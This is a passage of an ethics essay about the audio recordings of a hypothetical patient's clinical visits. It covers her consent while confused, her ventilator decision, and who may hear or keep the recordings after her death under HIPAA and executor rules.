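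In September she comes into hospital with pneumonia and is confused. Her son, whom she appointed as her healthcare proxy, is there to discuss whether she would want a ventilator. The doctor points to the phone and asks if she minds being recorded. She says the phone is a radio. Her son thinks she would agree, because she always liked it when the doctor looked at her instead of the screen. The doctor starts the recorder, and she pushes the phone off the table.

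The doctor should stop recording. The patient may only have wanted the space for her tea, but in that case the doctor loses only a few minutes to typing, while carrying on could mean recording a frightened woman against her will. The next morning she is clear-headed, correctly explains what the phone does and agrees to have it on. She and her son then discuss the ventilator with the doctor, and she decides against it.

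She dies six days later. The vendor deletes audio after 30 days, so it will keep its recording of that conversation for another 24 days. The archive also has a copy, along with recordings of her visits since the spring.

Her son's authority to make healthcare decisions for her generally ends when she dies. Under HIPAA, the executor or administrator of her estate then makes decisions about her health information, which the law protects for 50 years after her death. If she named her sister as executor, the sister, not the son, has the legal say over records of conversations that he attended and she did not.

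HIPAA lets the hospital share information with relatives involved in the patient's care, as long as it is relevant to their involvement and she hadn't objected. The hospital can therefore play the recording to her son, but it doesn't have to. The sister could ask for a copy as executor, but she may have no more right to it than the patient had. In *Raphael*, a Washington State court refused a living patient the audio of a visit, so an executor there would probably be refused too.

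The son has good reasons to be allowed to listen to this recording. In the following weeks he may doubt whether his mother really refused the ventilator, and hearing her say it could spare him years of guilt. It may also be the last recording of her voice. But the earlier recordings may include things she would not have wanted him to hear. She may have told the doctor in April that she was afraid of her son's drinking, or mentioned a child she gave up for adoption.

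After a patient dies, the hospital could let relatives hear recordings of conversations they took part in, unless the patient had objected. It could play them other recordings only if the patient had agreed to this. A clinician should offer to sit with relatives while they listen, since hearing the conversation again could be painful. If relatives disagree about who may listen, the hospital would need to involve the patient's executor.

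The archive can probably keep its copies. US research rules on consent protect living people, and under certain conditions HIPAA allows research on the information of people who have died. But she refused to let companies use the recordings, and her death is no reason to ignore that. Her son is alive and his voice is on the last recording, so he should be able to have his part removed. If the archive can't separate the voices, it may have to delete the whole conversation.

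Barr, Gramling and Vosoughi also warn against treating recordings as a commodity. The risk is greatest after a patient dies, because recordings of people's last conversations are hard to collect, which could make them valuable to companies, and the patient can no longer notice a new use or withdraw. The safest rule is to allow no use after death that the patient hadn't accepted while alive. Otherwise, an executor might agree to a use the patient had refused.

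Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if someone had asked the patient what she wanted. The conversation in which a patient names a proxy is a better place to ask than a form at diagnosis: "If you couldn't tell us yourself, who should decide about the recordings? Would you want your family to hear them?" The hospital should also tell the family the deletion date while there is still time to ask for the recordings. The PCCRI team sent families a bereavement card, and a hospital could phone the son the same week to tell him he has until the end of the month.
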